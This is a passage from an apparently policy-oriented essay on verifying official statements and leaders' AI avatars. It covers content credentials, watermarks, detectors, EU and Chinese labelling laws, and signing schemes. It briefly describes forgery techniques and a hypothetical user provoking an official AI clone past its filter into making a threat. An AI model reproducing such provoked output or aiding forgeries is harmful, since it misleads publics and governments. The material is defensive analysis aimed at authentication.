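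Missing credentials are stronger evidence of forgery when fewer genuine files lose theirs. Suppose a ministry signs all its videos, and 100 of them are circulating alongside 10 forgeries without credentials, so about 9 percent of the videos are forged. If platforms strip the credentials from 90 of the genuine videos, 100 videos have none and 10 percent of those are forged, so missing credentials are almost no evidence of forgery. If platforms strip them from only 5, two-thirds of the videos without credentials are forged. Social media is probably closer to the first case at present, while the second could already hold on a ministry's own website.

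Missing credentials also don't prove that a leaked recording is fake. A guest who secretly records the minister at dinner won't have the ministry's key, so a genuine recording and a forged one would both be unsigned. A minister who always signs his videos could cite the missing signature to disown either one.

### Real signatures on false pictures

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within days a user, Adam Horshack, found that the multiple-exposure mode could combine a picture already on the memory card with a new shot, and that the camera would sign the result as a photograph it had taken. He got it to sign an AI-generated image this way. Nikon suspended the service in early September and then revoked all the certificates it had issued, including those used to sign genuine photographs.

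Nikon's flaw could be exploited without stealing a key. When a key is stolen, a time stamp can limit the damage, because files signed before the theft are still credible. Time stamps helped less with Nikon's flaw because it had existed since the signing feature's release, so no signed files predated it.

Signing keys can be stolen. In 2010 and 2011 the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted them from Canon and Nikon cameras that used older authentication systems. It then published fake pictures that passed the makers' checks, including one of an astronaut with a Soviet flag on the Moon. Kherraz explains that if manufacturers give every camera its own key, a thief compromises only one camera, but anyone can link all the photographs that a journalist has taken with it. If thousands of cameras share a key, the journalist is safer, but one theft casts doubt on pictures from all of them. He suggests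 giving each camera a set of keys and having it pick one at random for each picture.

A forger may not need the signing key. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2019) describes playing a deepfake on a screen and filming the screen with an approved camera. The camera then signs an accurate statement that it captured those images. Sony's system also records depth, which helps expose a flat screen. A signed location would also help if the leader was supposedly speaking from his office but the camera was somewhere else.

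An identity signature protects against tricks such as filming a screen better than a camera's signature does. Someone who films a screen can get the camera to sign the video, but can't sign it in a ministry's name without the ministry's key.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot that loses the signed record. In one simple method, a program secretly picks a random half of a picture's million pixels, makes each one step brighter on a scale from 0 to 255, and makes the rest one step darker. Nobody can see the difference. The average brightness of the two halves now differs by about 2, compared with usually less than 0.3 in an unmarked picture, so a detector that knows which pixels are in which half can spot the mark. Cropping away three-quarters of the picture would still leave 250,000 pixels, which is plenty if the detector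 can work out which ones they are.

Google's SynthID, the watermark that fact-checkers found in Khamenei's portrait, uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but it also spreads a faint signal across the picture. Neither a check for this watermark nor a deepfake detector can distinguish an official avatar's videos from forged ones.

Watermarks can also help recover credentials that are missing from a file. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* describes how software reads a short identifier from the watermark and uses it to look up a stored copy. A fingerprint, a number calculated from the picture's appearance, can help find the stored copy without anything hidden in the file, but similar pictures can produce a false match.

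A watermark can hold very little data, and attackers can sometimes remove it or copy it onto another file. If a forger copies the mark from a real ministry video into a fake, looking it up leads to the genuine record of the ministry video. Viewers have to notice for themselves that the record doesn't match the video they are watching, as they would with a QR code copied from one of Victoria Shi's videos.

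Kherraz worries most about attackers who add an AI watermark to a real picture. If someone did this to a genuine recording of a minister taking a bribe, the minister could cite a detector's accurate report that the file carries an AI tool's watermark.

### Signatures that survive cropping

Perazzo and colleagues designed a signature that stays valid when a website crops a picture, so nobody has to trust the website. The camera divides the picture into blocks and signs each block together with its position. It uses BLS signatures, which can be added together into a single signature that stays the same short length however many blocks it covers. To crop the picture, the website adds up the signatures of the blocks it keeps and discards the others, which it can do without the secret key. The camera uses a new temporary key for every picture, so a forger can't mix blocks from two pictures.

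Any other change breaks the signature, including compression, which social platforms apply to nearly everything. The researchers say an efficient scheme covering both cropping and compression is still an open problem. Other methods can prove that a picture has only been resized or blurred, but they take much more computation.

Cropping can also mislead. Bismarck made the Ems telegram more insulting largely by shortening it, and a similar signature for text could have stayed valid on the shortened version. The croppable scheme's signature also covers the image's original width and height, so software could at least warn viewers that part of the picture is missing.

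### Certifying real images without a signature

Most pictures have no signature, so researchers are still looking for ways to judge them by their content. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty deepfake detectors on images from ten generators. The best detector available when each generator came out was 99.5 percent accurate on images from 2022 generators but only 76 percent accurate on images from 2026 generators. When the researchers added tiny changes designed to fool the detectors, the accuracy of all twenty fell below 2 percent.

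Their alternative is to test whether a known generator could have made the picture. The software tries to recreate it with each generator. If one produces a close copy, the software gives no verdict, since anyone with that generator could have made the original. If none does, the software certifies the picture as authentic. They set the threshold for a close copy so that the software wrongly certifies at most 1 percent of generated images.

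This design is admirably cautious, but it can certify fewer real images as generators improve. A generator from 2022 failed to recreate 1,116 of 3,000 images from Reddit, while generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79. As that number falls, each certificate also becomes less reliable. Suppose the software examines 1,000 real images and 1,000 generated ones. At the 2022 rate, it would certify 372 real images and at most 10 fakes, so fewer than 3 percent of its certificates would be wrong. At the highest 2024 rate, it would certify about 26 real images, and 10 fakes could make up 28 percent of its certificates.

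A leader at a podium in front of a flag is presumably one of the easier scenes to recreate, so the software would probably give no verdict on most official speeches. Governments that want people to be able to check their videos will have to sign them.

### Which governments sign

Few governments are known to attach Content Credentials to their official media. The clearest example is the US Defense Department, whose public media service, DVIDS, distributes photographs and video from the American armed forces. C2PA's deployment guidance cites DVIDS as a model for letting visitors click on a picture and see its credentials. These credentials help with a forged photograph of an American ship, for example, but DVIDS is a publicity service, and the armed forces don't send orders through it.

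Other public bodies are at an earlier stage. A workshop presentation from the DLF (2026), an association of digital libraries, describes a group with a Library of Congress contact address that is exploring how governments, libraries, archives and museums could use the standard. The French embassy in Washington hosted a briefing on it in October 2024. France's public broadcaster, France Télévisions, already signs its daily news programme, but its signature on a clip of the president would show only that it aired the clip.

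The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the American agency published that January with its Australian, Canadian and British partners, is the most detailed official advice. It urges organisations to start preparing now and recommends that they:

- keep the data attached to their media intact through every stage of storage, editing and publication;
- decide whether to add credentials during filming, during editing or just before release;
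- store originals securely, preferably where nobody can change them;
- add watermarks and fingerprints so that people can recover a lost record;
- show the credentials to the public.

The agencies pay special attention to media of senior officials, whom forgers are most likely to imitate. They reason that if an official signs everything, an unsigned fake is harder to pass off as real. They also caution that "Lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy", since people may have good reasons to withhold it. Viewers can follow both pieces of advice only if they know which officials sign everything, so an office that adopts the practice should announce it.

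Buying compliant tools may take a while. C2PA began testing products for compliance in June 2025 and had passed 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Older equipment is also still in use, and the agencies mention an early flaw in which checking software trusted certificates that people had issued to themselves.

C2PA extended the standard to live video in version 2.3, but IPTC reported in July 2026 that nobody had yet put this into regular use. Until someone does, people watching a president speak live during a crisis will have to wait for the president's office to publish a signed recording before they can check any Content Credentials.

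## Laws and proposals for marking leaders' AI output

Governments can mostly choose whether to sign their videos, but laws in the European Union and China now require labels on many of those made with AI. The labels show how a video was made, but not whether the leader approved it.

### Europe's rules, clause by clause

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied since 2 August 2026. It places some duties on *providers*, who put an AI system into service under their own name, and others on *deployers*, who use one in their work. A ministry that builds an avatar and publishes its videos is both. Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which do not bind the courts.

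Under the first clause, a provider must design a chatbot or talking avatar so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the system must also tell anyone who asks. PMX AI's introduction would probably have met this standard. If an office mixes a clone's replies with human ones, it must mark the clone's replies unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them. An office that secretly swapped the president for his clone mid-call would break the rule.

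The guidelines address authority most directly in a passage on AI agents, which carry out tasks such as negotiating contracts. An agent must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". A clone arranging a port visit would have to name the president, but that would not show he had agreed to its offer. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that the EU's digital identity wallets could store proof of an agent's identity and authorisations. This would be useful, but Article 50 doesn't require it.

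The second clause requires providers to mark AI-made sound, images, video and text so that software can detect them. Providers may use watermarks or signed records such as Content Credentials, but they don't have to keep a full history of each file. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply.

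Deployers must also label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without special software. The Act's definition doesn't depend on the maker's intent, so a deepfake need not be meant to deceive. The Commission's examples include a video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech, and a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees. A president's official avatar is therefore a deepfake in EU law even if he approved every word. A realistic face that belongs to nobody also counts, so the rule would cover a spokesman like the Emirati Zayed.

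This duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. For example, Article 50 doesn't require a hobbyist to label a fake declaration of war he posts on social media, but it does require a president's press office to label a New Year greeting from the president's avatar. Other laws may still apply to the hobbyist, and the company that provides the AI tool must still mark its output.

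### The exception for text that a person has checked

AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest also needs a label. An exception, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, covers text that has undergone "human review or editorial control" and for which a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility.

Under the Commission's standard for this review, someone who knows the subject must examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting the spelling is not enough, and the exception lapses if an AI system makes substantive changes after the reviewer signs off. The office should also publish the name and contact details of whoever is responsible. One example of reviewed text is a public safety warning that AI drafts and an official approves before it goes out.

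That is close to a definition of an authorised statement, but it does little to help readers recognise one. A carefully approved AI draft needs no label, so it looks just like a text that a person wrote alone, or one from an office that ignored the law. The exception covers only text. If a foreign minister approves a written statement and has his avatar read it aloud, the video needs a label but the written version does not.

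A voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026, gives providers and deployers a standard way to comply. It includes an optional EU icon for labels, and its signatories commit to having policies for human review, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and a board of member states have judged the code adequate, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Organisations join by sending in a form, which someone "with sufficient authority to bind" them should sign, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, but nobody has to show such authority for what an avatar says.

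Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a prime minister's office may face only a small fine or none. The rules formally apply to foreign governments that post deepfakes on the open internet, but collecting a fine from one would be very difficult. The Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, under the provision quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. An army might therefore be able to use an avatar to threaten a neighbouring country without labelling it as AI.

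### China's two labels

China's rules for labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025. Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that four government bodies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, jointly issued the rules, which require both a visible label and a hidden one. The hidden label is stored in the file's data and gives the content type, the service provider's name or code, and an identifying number, according to Asia Growth Partners' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Measures*.

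Chinese platforms have more duties than European ones. They must check posts for the hidden label and, depending on what they find, warn viewers that a post is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. Users must also declare AI content when they post it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). A user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label but must then take responsibility for labelling it. The provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The police, but not a foreign embassy, could use that record to trace a forger.

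In February 2026 Yu Yonghe, an official at China's internet regulator, wrote that labelling makes it possible to identify what is AI-generated, who generated it and where it came from (Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). Here "who" means the provider named in the hidden label, which is the company whose service made the file, not the person who appears to speak in it.

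Suppose three videos announce that a country is closing a strait. The first shows the president's avatar reading a text he approved, the second shows his AI clone improvising, and the third is a propaganda firm's forgery. Both sets of rules call for an "AI-generated" label on all three, but neither requires anyone to show that the president decided to close the strait. The firm will probably leave its label off. If viewers come to treat unlabelled videos as real, a video that the president's office labelled honestly will look more suspicious than the forgery.

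### The American plan to authenticate official statements

The United States tried to make genuine government content recognisable, whether or not AI had helped to make it. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 responded partly to "weakened trust in government communications", as Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, put it. Section 4.5 of the order set out three steps:

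1. Within 240 days, the Commerce Department would report on ways to authenticate content, trace its history and detect AI output.
2. Within another 180 days, it would turn the report into guidance.
3. Within 180 days of that, the White House budget office would tell government agencies how to label and authenticate what they publish.

Even if everyone had met every deadline, agencies would not have received their instructions until June 2025.

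In January 2024 a robocall in a fake Biden voice urged New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The next month Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told Business Insider that his colleagues were working on a way to verify presidential statements and videos cryptographically. The White House apparently announced no working system before Biden left office.

Such a system would have let anyone who checked see that the robocall was fake. It would not have settled the later dispute over Biden's autopen, because a signature from a key held by his staff would not have shown whether he made the decisions himself.

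Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His AI Action Plan of that July treats deepfakes mainly as a problem of false evidence in court. He could not revoke the Pentagon's trial of signed media in the same way, because Congress had ordered it in the defence act for 2024. The United States therefore still has a way to check military photographs, but no comparable system for presidential statements.

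In Malaysia, Amirudin Shari, a vice-president of the prime minister's party, PKR, called for guidelines on 21 October 2026 amid fears that AI could be used to manipulate the public (Sheik Mazrul, 2026, *Amirudin dodges call for Anwar to address fake social media support allegations*). He was speaking in a budget debate in which another member of parliament had raised an alleged AI-driven influence operation, not PMX AI. Guidelines against covert manipulation would be worth having, but they could leave the status of an official chatbot's answers as unclear as it was in July.

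### WordSig: signing words while speaking them

A leader could also sign a speech without relying on the camera or the broadcaster. Critch (2022), in *WordSig*, proposed that speakers display a phone showing a changing series of QR codes:

1. The first code contains the speaker's public key and name.
2. The phone groups the speaker's words into two-second segments and shows a new code for each.
3. Each code contains the current words and a signature for the previous segment.
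4. A viewer's app reads the codes from the video and checks the signatures against the words.

At a press conference, twenty broadcasters could film the same phone without agreeing on any technical standard. The signatures are part of the picture, so they should survive compression and even being refilmed from a screen, as long as the codes stay legible. Holding up the phone is also some evidence that the speaker means to be on the record, since Reagan, for example, probably would not have done it for a sound check.

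The technology is cheap, but the leader has to carry the phone, somebody has to guard the key, and viewers need a genuine app. Critch thought politicians would be hard to persuade and hoped that celebrities would adopt it first. He also warned that viewers might see the codes and trust the video without scanning them.

The signature covers only the words. In Critch's example, a police chief points at the man beside her and says, "This man is not a fugitive." A forger can replace him with an actual fugitive and her signature remains valid, so she has to say the man's name.

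The design also has a flaw he seems not to have intended. He wanted to stop editors from taking words out of context, but his printed algorithm signs each segment separately, with no date or number. Suppose a president says "Nobody should believe that" in one segment and "we are at war" in the next. A forger could delete the first segment and redraw the codes so that the remaining signatures line up, and the app would accept the result. Signing each segment together with the date and the previous signature would prevent this. The forger could still end the clip after "We will attack", cutting off "only if they attack us first", so the speech would also need a final code to mark its end.

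### A public register of statements

In a public register, a government would list every official statement with its text, date, serial number and signature, mark any statement it later withdrew, and announce that anything not listed is unofficial. The register would contain only what somebody had decided to issue, unlike the log suggested for PMX AI, which would have recorded whatever the chatbot said.

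A similar registration rule already exists for treaties. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, states must register their treaties with the UN, and they can't rely on an unregistered one before UN bodies, including the International Court of Justice. Egypt also registered a unilateral declaration about the Suez Canal in 1957. But the court held in 1994, in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, that an unregistered agreement can still be binding. Likewise, a leader's clear promise on television might bind the government even if its own rule required registration and the promise was never registered.

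The register's main expense would be staff, because officials would have to be on duty day and night to approve and enter statements. A government could also show different versions of the register to different readers, such as a mild one to foreign embassies and a fierce one to voters. If the register chains its entries together, as the PMX AI log would have done, two readers shown different versions can detect this by comparing the latest hash each has received.

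Someone who stole the ability to add entries to a register of official statements could do more damage than if there were no register, because people would trust what they found there. But the register is more likely to fail because a leader doesn't wait to use it. The first time a president announces a real ceasefire on social media and his staff register it three hours later, people will learn that a missing entry doesn't prove a statement is fake.

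### Asking through a crisis channel

Governments could also use their existing hotlines to ask about doubtful statements. One side would send a copy of the statement, and the other would answer "ours", "not ours" or "ours, but withdrawn" within an agreed time, perhaps 30 minutes. This would cost little where a hotline exists, but most pairs of countries have none.

The channel is useless if nobody answers, as when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. A government may also avoid asking, because the question can reveal what it has overheard. If Chinese intelligence had intercepted the supposed Marcos order on a private line, asking Manila about it would have exposed the interception. A forger could also release 200 clips in an hour, keeping officials too busy to respond to the one that mattered.

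A government can lie over a hotline, but a false denial there is a deliberate act, and the same government may soon need the other side to believe what it says.

### An illustrative scheme with three keys

No government is known to use the following arrangement, which combines parts of these proposals to show how they might work together:

1. *Three keys.* The leader's key is on a card and works only with a second official's card. Two press officers must agree to use the office's key. The stand-in's key sits on its server and signs every reply automatically, under the name "automated assistant".
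2. *A list of excluded subjects.* The leader signs and publishes a list of subjects on which the stand-in has no authority, such as military action, borders, treaties, tariffs and pending court cases.
3. *A public log.* Every statement and reply leaves an entry showing which key signed it. Official statements appear in full, while private chats appear only as hashes.
4. *Automatic suspension.* The stand-in's key stops working after 24 hours unless the leader and an official from another department renew it together.

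The fourth rule doesn't require anyone to declare the leader incapacitated, which officials might be slow to do. But an outage could reveal his death to an enemy. The office could make outages less revealing by switching the stand-in off on a random tenth of days. Suppose that in wartime there is a 1 percent chance on a given day that the leader has died or lost contact. If the stand-in is never off for any other reason, an outage makes that certain. With random outages, a day offline raises the chance to only about 9 percent, from 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1). This cover would become much less effective after two or three days offline.

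Suppose a forged video shows the president threatening to sink every foreign ship in a strait at six o'clock. A neighbouring country's software finds no signature from any of the three keys and no entry in the log, so under the published rules the video is not an official statement. It could still be a genuine secret recording, and the neighbour would be wise to ask over the hotline and watch the fleet. Stealing the stand-in's key would be of little use to a forger, because military action is on the excluded list and requires both the president's card and the second official's.

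In another case, a user spends an hour provoking the real clone until it makes the same threat, and a filter meant to stop such replies misses it. The signature is valid and the hash is in the log, so the office can't deny that its clone produced the words. But the neighbour can see that the threat came from the automated assistant, on a subject where the president had said in advance that it did not speak for him. That also makes it very hard to argue that the clone's words bind the state. The office then publishes a correction signed with its own key.

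The scheme works less well when it is unclear whether a remark falls under a listed topic, since a remark about fishing rights can also be about a border. It also doesn't excuse the state if the clone discloses a secret that a treaty protects. Voters who see only a screenshot of the clone's threat may still demand that the president carry it out.

### Leaders who would rather be able to deny it

The scheme may fail because leaders don't want it. Deniability has sometimes helped keep the peace. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, which helped end the Cuban missile crisis. A few days later the ambassador brought a letter setting out the arrangement, and Robert Kennedy handed it back. President Kennedy could not have admitted to the bargain without angering Turkey and many Americans, and he might not have offered it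 if he had needed to sign it.

This is a good argument for allowing private, unsigned conversations, and the scheme does allow them. An envoy can still make an offer that his government will deny. A president can also sign a vague warning that doesn't commit him to a particular response.

A leader who published a list of subjects his clone may not discuss would lose the ability to let it threaten a neighbouring country, wait to see whether the threat works and then blame the software. Some leaders would want to keep that option, and nothing in the European or Chinese labelling rules would stop them from launching a clone without publishing a list. A neighbouring country could still ask such a leader, before any crisis, whether his clone may speak about war, and take a refusal to answer into account.
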